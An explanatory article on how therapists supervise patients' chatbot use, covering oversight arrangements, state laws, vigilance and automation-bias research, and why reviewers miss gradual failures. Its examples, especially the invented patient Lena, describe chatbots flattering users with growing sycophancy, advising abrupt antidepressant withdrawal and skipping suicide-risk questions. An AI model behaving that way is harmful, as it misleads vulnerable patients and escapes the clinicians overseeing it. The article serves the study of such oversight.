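# What clinician supervision of patients' chatbots can and cannot catch

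## Ways clinicians supervise patients' chatbot use

Clinician supervision is any arrangement that makes a licensed clinician responsible for noticing and correcting problems in how a patient uses a chatbot. The need for it arose when people who see a therapist every week or two began talking to chatbots between sessions, often about the same troubles. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write fluent replies to users' messages. Some are general products such as ChatGPT, and others are built for use alongside therapy. Supervision has no standard form, and how much a therapist can learn about a patient's chatbot use between sessions depends mostly on the arrangement.

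An invented patient, Lena, illustrates the differences. She sees her therapist every second Thursday and talks to a chatbot most nights, so she has about ten conversations between appointments. In the fourth, the chatbot wrongly tells her that she can safely stop her antidepressant all at once. In the eighth, she writes after midnight that she would rather not wake up. She also keeps returning to a quarrel with her sister. The chatbot takes her side a little more firmly each time, and by the tenth conversation she has decided to cut her sister off.

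The replies about the sister show sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. The sycophancy grows in steps so small that no single reply looks clearly wrong. The result is a cross-session harm, which a reader can see only by considering many conversations together. Other cross-session harms include growing dependence on the chatbot and a delusion that hardens over weeks.

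### What the therapist sees

Six arrangements are in use or under discussion, and a clinic or company can combine several of them.

| Arrangement | What the clinician sees | When | Power over the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in session | What Lena remembers and chooses to tell | Up to two weeks later | None, except through Lena |
| Reading transcripts the patient brings | The conversations Lena picks | At the appointment | None, except through Lena |
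| Periodic review through a provider portal | Potentially all ten conversations | When the therapist logs in | Switching it on or off, where the product allows |
| Alert-based supervision | The conversation that set off the detector | Soon after the message, if the therapist is looking | Deciding whether a paused chatbot resumes |
| Approval before release | Every draft reply | Before Lena sees it | Complete, one reply at a time |
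| Review by a company's central clinical team | A selection of many patients' conversations | Usually afterwards | Changing the chatbot for all users; Lena's own therapist has no part in it |

Asking is easy and works with any chatbot, but it relies on Lena to know what is worth mentioning. She believes the advice about the antidepressant and finds the replies about her sister supportive, so she has no reason to report either as a problem. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (Nadkarni, Faust, Matta and colleagues, 2026) includes a case vignette that shows this difficulty over several months. Ms A, a 27-year-old paralegal with an anxiety disorder, began using a chatbot on a friend's recommendation. Six months later her score on a standard anxiety questionnaire had dropped from 16 to 8, and she credited the chatbot, so a doctor who asked about it at that visit would have heard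 that it was helping. By nine months her score had risen to 18, and she had noticed that the chatbot mostly mirrored her own language, which at times fed her rumination, and that she felt more isolated from her peers.

With transcripts, the therapist doesn't have to rely on what Lena remembers. She can see the wrong advice in the fourth conversation if Lena brings that transcript. If Lena brings only the latest conversation about her sister, the therapist can see where the drift ended but has to guess where it began. She can then suggest that Lena change the chatbot's settings or delete what it has stored about her, but Lena has to make those changes herself.

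With a general-purpose chatbot, supervision usually ends there, because the company holds the logs and the therapist has no account for reading them. Nadkarni and colleagues separate tools that patients can use without clinical oversight from those inside clinical systems such as health records and patient portals, where medical privacy law normally applies. A clinician's recommendation does not move a chatbot from the first group to the second. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Grando and Solomonides (2026) present a hypothetical case they wrote for a policy meeting of the American Medical Informatics Association. A care team recommends a chatbot to a man leaving hospital after a month of detox and therapy. Over several weeks he tells it thoughts that he no longer shares with his therapist or family, and no alert goes out. When the family raises concerns, the team cannot see what the chatbot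 recorded or how it replied.

Products built for supervised care let clinicians see more of the record. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe one from Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists. It has a control panel where therapists can read their clients' conversations and turn the chatbot off. Lena's therapist could read all ten conversations there before the appointment. Of the six arrangements, only this one lets someone who knows Lena see the whole quarrel with the sister. But the therapist may not have time to read the conversations, and she might not recognise the drift if she did.

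The same product also uses alerts. A second language model checks each message as it arrives for signs such as suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms or violence at home. When it finds a serious one, the software pauses the conversation, shows crisis contacts and notifies the therapist. Such a detector is designed to catch messages like the one Lena sent after midnight. It would probably miss the danger in her fourth conversation, which lay in the chatbot's reply, because it looks for warning signs in what the patient types. A therapist who gets many false alarms may also stop responding to alerts carefully, which hospital researchers call alert fatigue.

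The strictest arrangement requires a therapist to approve each reply before the patient sees it. Because a reply awaiting approval cannot reach Lena at midnight, this method suits written exercises or a treatment plan better than a conversation. It also encourages automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The term also covers trusting an absence of alerts, since a therapist who receives none for two weeks may conclude that nothing happened. And because the therapist approves one reply at a time, they see the quarrel with the sister unfold in the same small steps as Lena does.

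At Grow Therapy, a central clinical team of psychologists and social workers reads a subset of conversations, which they choose largely by automated quality scores, along with a random sample for comparison. These reviewers can have the company rewrite the chatbot's instructions, which no individual therapist can do. But they may never open Lena's conversations, and if they do, they read them as an example of how the product behaves.

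### What professional guidance and the law ask of clinicians

The American Psychological Association (APA) issued two documents on the subject in 2025. Its health advisory, American Psychological Association (2025), covers consumer chatbots and wellness apps that people use with or without a health provider's direct oversight, but not the tools that providers use in their own work. The other document gives ethical guidance for psychologists. The blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2025) summarises this guidance as a duty to put patient safety first, protect privacy and stay competent when using AI, and Scult and colleagues cite its emphasis on substantive clinician oversight.

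Nadkarni and colleagues advise primary care doctors to record in the notes what they discuss with patients about chatbots, and not to recommend a chatbot as a substitute for care, especially when the patient has active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or severe substance use. They also warn that a clinician who builds AI recommendations into treatment without supervising them may be guilty of negligent delegation.

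State law in the US goes further, and in several states it rules out most of the methods in the table above. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, enacted in August 2025, bars licensed professionals from letting AI "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication", which it defines broadly enough to include emotional support and reassurance. Reading the conversation afterwards does not make this legal. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it, so approval before release is still allowed for documents. The Act also forbids professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", which very likely covers detectors for suicidal thoughts. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation. The definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so on a plain reading these limits do not bind psychiatrists.

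The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), which explicitly covers psychiatrists, forbids providers to use AI in connection with care they give directly to a patient. Providers may still use AI for administrative work, but they must independently check the accuracy of any session notes or billing records it helps produce. Failure to do so counts as unprofessional conduct.

Neither the Nevada nor the Illinois statute mentions therapists who ask about a chatbot the patient found on their own or read a transcript the patient brings in. Nevada bars companies from offering systems "specifically programmed" to deliver mental health care, and Illinois exempts public self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, so patients in both states can probably still use general-purpose chatbots. If so, the two laws prohibit the arrangements that give a therapist the fullest view of a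 patient's chatbot use and leave those that depend on the patient's account.

By contrast, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI. It bars suppliers from selling or sharing users' health information, except when a health care provider requests it with the user's consent. Lena's therapist could therefore lawfully obtain her records with her consent, but has no duty to request them. A second Utah provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots*, gives suppliers a defence against charges of unlicensed practice if they file and follow a written policy. The policy must describe, among other things, how licensed therapists take part in development and review, how the company tests the chatbot before and after launch, and how it responds in real time to acute risk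 of physical harm. Utah thus places oversight mainly with the supplier and the clinicians it involves, and requires little of the patient's own therapist.

More states have since joined Illinois and Nevada in restricting AI therapy chatbots. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, with Rhode Island's law due to take effect on January 1, 2027. In November 2026, Ruder (2026) counted seven states with bans in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*. Colorado's law is the most specific about timing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) lets AI take part in therapeutic communication only during "synchronous, real-time interaction" between the professional, the AI system and the client. A therapist who only reads the chat log afterward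 does not meet that standard.

California nearly joined them with Senate Bill 903, which would have stopped AI from interacting independently with therapy clients and required a professional to review any treatment plan it generated (Becker's Behavioral Health, *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk*). The governor vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026 (LegiScan, *Mental health professionals*, 2026).

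Federal rules depend on what a company claims its product does. Nadkarni and colleagues explain that most consumer mental health chatbots are marketed as wellness products and so fall outside Food and Drug Administration oversight, while software that diagnoses or treats a psychiatric disorder may count as a medical device and need review before sale. They add that a growing number of companies imply that their products provide therapy without using the words that would trigger review. Even for cleared products, checks after release remain limited.

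The European Union has written human oversight into law more directly. Article 14 of its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The overseer must also keep automation bias in mind. Software that is itself a medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, and the 2024 text gave makers of such devices until August 2027 to comply. A general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose is not a medical device, so these rules would not help Lena's therapist if Lena used one.

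### Does supervision make chatbot use safe?

These rules rest on different beliefs about what a supervising clinician can achieve. The most confident view comes from Sabet-Sharghi (2026), a psychiatrist who recommends chatbots to some of his patients. In *AI-assisted therapy*, he argues that the difference between harm and benefit lies in supervision and hardly at all in the algorithm. He has patients work out with a clinician what problem they are trying to understand before they turn to the AI, and at follow-up visits he goes over what they worked on and corrects distortions. He fairly points out that a human therapist's biases can steer a treatment for years with nobody reviewing them, whereas a chatbot leaves text that someone can check. But he writes from his own practice and doesn't say how many distortions he caught, and he could not count the ones he missed. His claim holds only if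 clinicians notice flawed advice when they see it and patients show it to them.

Scult and colleagues think that requiring clinicians to read everything will fail at scale. They argue that people are poor at watching for rare events, and that as a chatbot improves, its errors become rarer and the reviewer's work becomes more passive. They would have software score every conversation and send clinicians the ones most likely to need their attention, a design they call human-on-the-loop. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, which sells a product built this way, and the other two advise it or collaborate with it. However, their argument about attention draws on older research from outside mental health and can be tested without relying on the company's claims. It applies most strongly to approval before release and to portals that hold hundreds of conversations. One therapist reading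 ten of Lena's conversations has an easier task, at least in terms of volume.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, a collection of expert answers, includes differing views on how much human oversight AI needs. The psychiatrist Daniel Barron argues that it depends entirely on the task. Booking appointments or giving standard sleep advice needs little oversight, while making a diagnosis needs a great deal. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team ran a trial of a therapy chatbot with humans monitoring it, would instead base oversight on the evidence of safety, and judges that no generative AI is ready to treat diagnosed conditions alone. Hank Greely would require human oversight unless those promoting the AI could show that it does as well without a human. Arthur Kleinman would always keep a human in the loop because AI has not been shown to be able to evaluate its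 own workings without bias.

Barron's rule is easiest to apply to software that does one thing, but a chatbot's task can change partway through a conversation. In one of Grow Therapy's test scenarios, a simulated client asks for advice on anxiety and only gradually reveals that she is taking more of her prescribed medication than she should. Anyone who set the level of oversight by her opening request would have chosen the lowest. Lena's eighth conversation may well have started just as routinely, with a question about sleep.

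## Theory: what a periodic reviewer can detect

Scult and colleagues base their case against having clinicians read everything on research that began in the Second World War. Radar operators on Royal Air Force patrols over the Bay of Biscay spent long flights watching for blips from German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more blips as a watch went on, according to *Workload Transition*, a National Academies volume. The air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

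### Watching for rare events

Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task, the Clock Test, in which a pointer moved round a dial in regular steps and volunteers reported the occasional double step. They caught fewer double steps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of such experiments, includes results from three laboratories where signals came about 30 times an hour. Within two hours, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two.

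Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to pay closer attention had no effect, which suggests that a policy telling therapists to read carefully may be a weak safeguard.

Psychologists still disagree about why a tired watcher misses more signals. She may lose some of her ability to tell a signal from the background, or she may see as well as before but want stronger evidence before she speaks up. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 42 studies and found that the ability itself declined in many kinds of task. Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that this could be an artefact. Most watchers raise almost no false alarms to begin with, so when they become more cautious, only their correct detections can fall much, and the standard formulas treat that as a loss of ability. Later analyses point to a third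 possibility, that attention lapses for a while. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that some of the measured loss is artefact, but that there are no grounds to dismiss all of it. The remedy depends on the cause. A break should help with lapses, but it probably won't help a therapist who has stopped expecting to find anything.

These findings apply only partly to transcripts, because the double step is gone in a moment, while a transcript stays on the screen and the therapist can reread it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between laboratory vigilance tasks and medical screening, where the image remains until the reader moves on. The vigilance decrement mainly matters for someone employed to read transcripts all day. Even then, detection declines but does not collapse, and the common claim that people cannot keep watch for longer than half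 an hour overstates the measured decline.

### When almost everything is fine

A closer parallel comes from radiology. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of a hospital screening service over nine months. They added them slowly enough that cancer stayed at about 1% of the cases the 14 radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by every one of the six readers in the laboratory.

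Besides the frequency of cancer, the two settings differed in that everyone in the laboratory knew it was a study, but that would more plausibly make people careless there than in the clinic. The radiologists could also look at the images for as long as they wanted, so the finding is more directly relevant to transcripts than Mackworth's is. The result supports Scult and colleagues' warning that review gets harder as chatbots improve.

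Other researchers have found the same effect in airport screeners and drivers, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it stubborn. But it isn't universal. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. A blatantly dangerous reply may be similarly hard to miss, even if such replies are rare.

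*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people became reluctant to report rare targets mainly when they learned after each decision whether they had been right. After a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers, they came to expect nothing. Without feedback, the reluctance shrank or disappeared, and in some sorting tasks it reversed, so that people widened the rare category to include milder cases.

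A therapist who reads transcripts gets almost no feedback of this kind, because nobody tells her which harmful replies she missed. She might therefore stay alert, or begin to see sycophancy in ordinary kindness. But she does see that the patient keeps coming to sessions apparently well, and she may take that as confirmation that she missed nothing. No experiment has tested which of these happens with chatbot transcripts.

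### Supervising a machine that usually works

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers of systems such as chemical plants and aircraft cockpits automate what they can and leave people the remaining tasks, which usually include noticing when the automation has failed. Noticing a failure takes skill and an up-to-date sense of what the process is doing, and people get both from running the process themselves. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its state.

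Periodic review puts the therapist in a similar position. She starts reading two weeks of conversations with little idea of how Lena and the chatbot have been talking. Knowing Lena gives her an advantage over a plant operator facing an unfamiliar fault, but she has to reconstruct the rest from text.

Bainbridge also noticed that automatic control can hide a failure. The controller keeps compensating for a fault, so the readings look normal until the problem is beyond control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A soothing chatbot could hide a patient's distress in the same way. Ms A's early improvement, for example, gave her doctor little reason to look closer.

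Another of her arguments applies less well here. She wrote that if a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for judging those decisions and has been given "an impossible task". But a clinic offers Lena a chatbot because it is available at midnight. Her therapist can still reasonably judge what it tells her, at least on matters within the therapist's training.

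Later writers have mostly supported Bainbridge. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three fields that depend on technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies she described remained. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the discipline's habit of treating variation in how people work as a fault to remove, and argues that few safety measures would function without that variation. A therapist's decision to ignore the checklist because Lena "doesn't sound like herself" is an example of the variation a standardised review might lose.

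Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute poor monitoring to how people allocate attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. On this account, it is reasonable for a therapist to skim when she has ten minutes before the appointment, a prescription query to answer and a note to finish, and the last twenty transcripts were fine. The account predicts that review will be worst where the chatbot is reliable and the clinician is busy, and suggests that protected reading time would help more than a reminder. Randomized trials that gave doctors wrong AI advice test a related question, whether people accept a bad recommendation that is already in front of them.

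### The odds of opening the right conversation

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer can't catch problems that appear only in conversations she doesn't read. In a hypothetical example, a patient talks to a chatbot twice a day and sees a clinician once a month. That makes 60 conversations between visits, and the clinician reads 5 of them at random.

If exactly one conversation is dangerous, the chance that it is among the five is

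n / N = 5 / 60 = 8.3%

where N is the number of conversations and n the number she reads. If b of the conversations are bad, the chance that she reads at least one is

1 − C(N − b, n) / C(N, n)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. The fraction is the chance that all five come from the harmless ones. With six bad conversations it is 0.579, so she opens at least one bad conversation 42% of the time.

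Opening it is only half the job. Suppose her sensitivity, the share of bad conversations she recognises when she reads them, is 60%. If her sample holds k bad conversations, she misses all of them with probability 0.4 to the power k. The chance that she recognises at least one is therefore

1 − Σ P(k) × (1 − s)^k

where s is her sensitivity and P(k) = C(b, k) × C(N − b, n − k) / C(N, n) is the chance of drawing exactly k bad ones. This comes to about 27%.

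| Conversations read, of 60 | One bad: she reads it | One bad: she recognises it | Six bad: she reads at least one | Six bad: she recognises at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3% | 5% | 42% | 27% |
| 20 | 33% | 20% | 92% | 75% |
| 60 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 99.6% |

Reading a small random sample of conversations is a reasonable way to detect a chatbot's frequent misbehavior, but it is likely to miss a single dangerous conversation. Reading more helps with both, but a clinician who reads everything still misses a single dangerous conversation four times in ten.

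The last column is too optimistic because the formula assumes that the clinician's misses are independent. Suppose all six bad conversations contain the same wrong claim about a drug, and the clinician believes it too. She will miss all six. If she always either caught all six or missed all six, reading all 60 conversations would give her a 60% chance of recognising the problem, the same as if there were only one bad conversation.

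The transcripts a clinician reviews are rarely a random sample. A patient who chooses which transcripts to bring may leave out embarrassing ones, and software that chooses them will find only the problems it can score.

### Why gradual change defeats conversation-by-conversation reading

The analysis so far assumes that some conversations are bad and that the clinician could in principle see which, but this assumption fails for gradual sycophancy. If every reply is acceptable when read alone, her sensitivity s to each is close to zero, and when s = 0 the last formula gives zero however many conversations she reads.

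As another invented example, suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how one-sidedly a chatbot supports the patient in a quarrel. The average score starts at 2 and rises by 0.05 per conversation, reaching about 5 after 60 conversations. Individual conversations vary around this trend with a standard deviation of 1, and the therapist objects to any score above 8. If she reads all 60 conversations and judges each one separately, the chance that she objects to any of them is below 1%.

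Now suppose she compares the first conversation with the last. They differ by almost 3 points, about twice the ordinary scatter of such a difference. The average of the first five differs from the average of the last five by more than four times the ordinary scatter for that comparison. She learns more from comparing these ten conversations than from reading all sixty one at a time. Her random five would also work fairly well if she compared them in date order, because the earliest and latest of five random picks are about 41 conversations apart on average. Industrial inspectors solve a related problem with cumulative-sum charts, which add up small deviations until they become visible.

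Therapists don't score one-sidedness precisely, and comparing earlier replies with later ones only finds change. It would miss a chatbot that was just as sycophantic on the first night as on the last. A change also isn't always a fault, since Lena's sister may really have behaved worse as the weeks went on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which classifies the ways that AI agents go wrong during long tasks, defines drift as divergence from an explicit reference such as a goal or plan. In therapy, the reference could be a goal the patient and therapist agreed on beforehand, such as Lena repairing things with her sister. The chatbot's later replies look wrong when compared with that goal, even though each followed naturally from the one before.

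Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Long-term Measurements* that safety tests for language models mostly look for harm visible at one moment, while many risks appear only over time. They say that persuasion spread thinly across sessions is harder to detect than manipulation within one. Their position paper doesn't measure how often this happens, but its point about detection follows from the arithmetic alone.

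### Failures by their shape in time

A reviewer catches a failure only if the evidence is in the record, she reads that part of it, and she can recognise the problem in the form she reads it. Missed failures can therefore be classified by which of these conditions was not met, regardless of the clinical topic.

| Failure | Example | What the reviewer needs | Does reading more conversations singly help? |
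|---|---|---|---|
| Single and obvious | The chatbot tells Lena to stop her antidepressant all at once | To open that conversation | Yes |
| Single and subtle | It puts her new restlessness after a dose change down to ordinary anxiety | Expert knowledge, or facts about Lena that the transcript lacks | Only if she can recognise the error |
| Omitted action | Lena writes that she would rather not wake up, and it offers sleep tips without asking about suicide | A clear idea of what should have been there | Only if she looks for what is missing |
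| Gradual | It takes her side against her sister a little more firmly each time | Early and late replies side by side | Hardly |
| Cross-session | She asks every night whether she is a bad person and gets the same sensible reassurance | Counts and patterns over weeks | Only if she keeps a tally |
| Outside the log | She discusses the quarrel with a second chatbot that the clinic knows nothing about | Another source, such as Lena or her family | No |

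Some cases, such as the quarrel with the sister, belong in two rows, but a failure can also be gradual or cross-session without being both. A chatbot can gradually start to flatter a patient within one very long conversation. Nightly reassurance can feed a compulsion even if the replies never change, so comparing the first reply with the last would find nothing wrong.

A reviewer can miss subtle failures and still feel sure that she hasn't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. Better presentation may not fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an agent's assumptions helped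 people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A tidy summary of Lena's fortnight might likewise save her therapist time without making the review safer.

These participants checked computer work, where a program either runs correctly or doesn't, whereas therapists judge something much less definite. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on overseeing AI for consisting mostly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual argument, with little about how people do it at work. This criticism applies to most of the evidence in this field, including the evidence on supervising patients' chatbots.

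Omissions are hard to catch because nothing in the transcript looks wrong. A reviewer who reads the chatbot's sleep tips will find them sound and may not notice the question it failed to ask. She can spot the missing question by checking any conversation that mentions death or self-harm against a short list of things the chatbot should have done.

A clinician cannot detect failures outside the log, however skillfully they read it. Scult and colleagues concede that a patient whose supervised chatbot has been paused could switch to a general-purpose one. They say their clients generally see the benefit of the supervised version, but they give no count of how many switch, and could hardly get one from the company's own records. The harm may also go unrecorded because the patient never mentions it to a chatbot, as might happen if Lena stops seeing friends.

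### When a second checker helps

One answer to a fallible reviewer is to add another, and language models are cheap enough to read everything. Whether this helps depends on which cases the second checker gets wrong. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, work through an invented audit of 1,000 medical cases. The clinician alone errs in 8.0% of them, the model alone in 6.0%, and both err together in 1.5%. That makes the clinician wrong in 9.5% of cases overall and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in

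0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71%

of cases. The 1.5% in the example is 2.1 times that, about 15 patients where independence would predict 7.

The correlation between the two sets of errors is only about 0.10, but it doubles the number of patients whom both checkers fail, compared with independent errors. The model is still useful because it correctly judges 80 of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong. However, someone has to act on the 140 disagreements, and the clinician was right in 60 of them.

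Errors overlap partly because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Adding a second person doesn't always help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study in which having two people search together didn't improve detection of rare targets.

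The overlap gets worse when one checker sees the other's answer first. In a later analysis of 58 cases from a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a model listed every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% when it answered first.

They therefore propose a paired-error audit before a hospital adopts a model:

1. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan for each case before they see the model's answer.
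2. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information.
3. Evaluators score both against a standard chosen in advance.
4. They sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the model wrong, only the clinician wrong, both wrong.
5. They compare the last group with what independence would predict, and repeat the exercise with clinicians using the model.

The hospital sets its limits beforehand. For instance, it might decide not to adopt the model if the clinician and model are both wrong more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, with a lower limit for cases that could cause serious harm. When the clinician and model disagree, a second clinician who has seen neither answer decides.

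Amoei and colleagues describe their proposal as conceptual. To their knowledge, nobody has published the four-way count for unaided clinicians and a fixed model on a hospital's own cases. The test would also need many cases. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits, because the estimate is so uncertain, and 60% of 20,000-case audits. A single therapy practice could not supply nearly that many cases.

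The audit would also need a different unit if it were applied to patients' chatbots. If each conversation counted as a case, a therapist and an automated evaluator could both pass each of Lena's ten talks about her sister, and the audit would count them all as "both right". To detect the drift, a case would have to cover several weeks of conversations, and experts would have to agree on what good chatbot use looks like over that period. It also matters that the evaluator is unlike the chatbot, because a language model trained to favor warm, agreeable answers may score another model's flattery as empathy. A therapist who shares Lena's view of her sister may make the same mistake.

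## Randomized trials: doctors given wrong AI advice

Long before chatbots, researchers studied how much clinicians trust software that suggests a diagnosis or warns about a prescription. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed this work in *Automation bias* and found that clinicians mostly did better with the software. They also noted that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. Average accuracy can rise even while some patients get worse care because their clinician replaced a correct judgment with a wrong suggestion.

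Researchers can measure these errors by giving clinicians wrong advice and seeing how their answers change. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read short written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. An ordinary AI model that explained its predictions raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, and a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

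Seeing explanations of the biased models' advice did not restore clinicians' accuracy. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how these explanations showed the AI relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have revealed the bias. The trial gives little support to the idea that a therapist could recognise a chatbot's bad advice by its bad reasons, although a written argument is probably easier to check than a marked-up image.

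### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a chatbot in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and was free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside conventional references. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. About 70% of doctors in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

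Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to graded the answers. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

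These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did about equally well on the other three, the loss on those with errors was twice as large, or roughly 28 points in the overall score and 37 in the first-choice diagnosis. Scores also varied more in the group with flawed advice, which would make sense if some doctors followed the errors and others avoided them.

The trial shows that these doctors were still open to error after 20 hours of AI training, including practice in critical evaluation. It doesn't show that AI training fails, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, because it had no untrained doctors to compare with. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. There is little other evidence on training. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making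 in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, and the few that examined clinicians' knowledge of AI found that it had no effect on their performance or made it worse.

The trial also lacked a group working without AI, which makes the 14 points hard to interpret. Wrong advice can talk a doctor out of a correct answer, or it can simply fail to provide the help that good advice would have given. An earlier trial by the same group suggests how much that help is worth. As Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) report in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors in it scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one, an adjusted gain of 27.5 points. Losing that much help on three cases out of six would lower the average by

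27.5 × 3/6 = 13.75 points

which is almost exactly the difference in the later trial. The two trials may have differed in their cases and participants, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, the result could in principle have come about without any doctor abandoning a correct answer.

In other experiments, wrong AI advice made participants much less accurate than they were without AI. This happened to Jabbour's participants and to 223 health professionals in a simulated study that *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes.

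For a supervising therapist, the two kinds of harm need different remedies. If she doesn't know that stopping an antidepressant suddenly can be dangerous, she will miss the error in Lena's fourth conversation however sceptical she is of AI. She needs that knowledge, or a colleague who has it. If she does know but the chatbot's confident wording persuades her otherwise, she needs a way to form her own view before she reads its reply.

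### Is the problem specific to AI?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to Qazi and colleagues calling their finding automation bias. They argue that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information on a doctor's reasoning, not a bias specific to automation. In their view, a misleading note from a colleague could have had the same effect.

In a 2021 experiment that Sánchez reviews, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians identical wrong advice and changed only its supposed author. The advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they were told it came from an AI system or a human expert. Jackson and colleagues also found two studies in which clinicians with a low opinion of AI accepted advice more often when they thought a person had given it. The evidence therefore favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu when the error is an explicit false statement.

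Omissions by the AI are a harder case for them. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI. Although nobody had told them anything false about those cancers, they seem to have taken the missing mark to mean that nothing was there. A trusted colleague who looked first and said nothing might have had the same effect, but the study didn't test that. It was also small and deliberately included unusually many AI errors. Still, it is the closest laboratory parallel to a therapist who hears nothing from an alert system for two weeks and assumes that Lena is well.

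If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, the risk to patients stays the same, because the doctors given flawed advice still did worse, but the choice of safeguard changes. Warning therapists not to trust machines would do little good if misplaced trust in machines isn't the cause. Therapists would need a way to check the content, such as a drug reference or a call to the prescriber. Replacing software with people wouldn't solve the problem either, because a note from a company's clinical team saying that Lena's conversations look fine could mislead her therapist as easily as an automated score.

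Their argument also raises a problem for the simplest form of supervision, asking the patient. By the tenth conversation, Lena may tell her therapist that her sister has always been controlling, without mentioning that the chatbot suggested the word. If wrong information misleads people no matter who delivers it, the chatbot's account of the quarrel can shape the therapist's thinking even if she never reads a transcript. Hearing the claim from Lena would weaken the bias if the bias depended on trust in machines instead.

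### Who answers first

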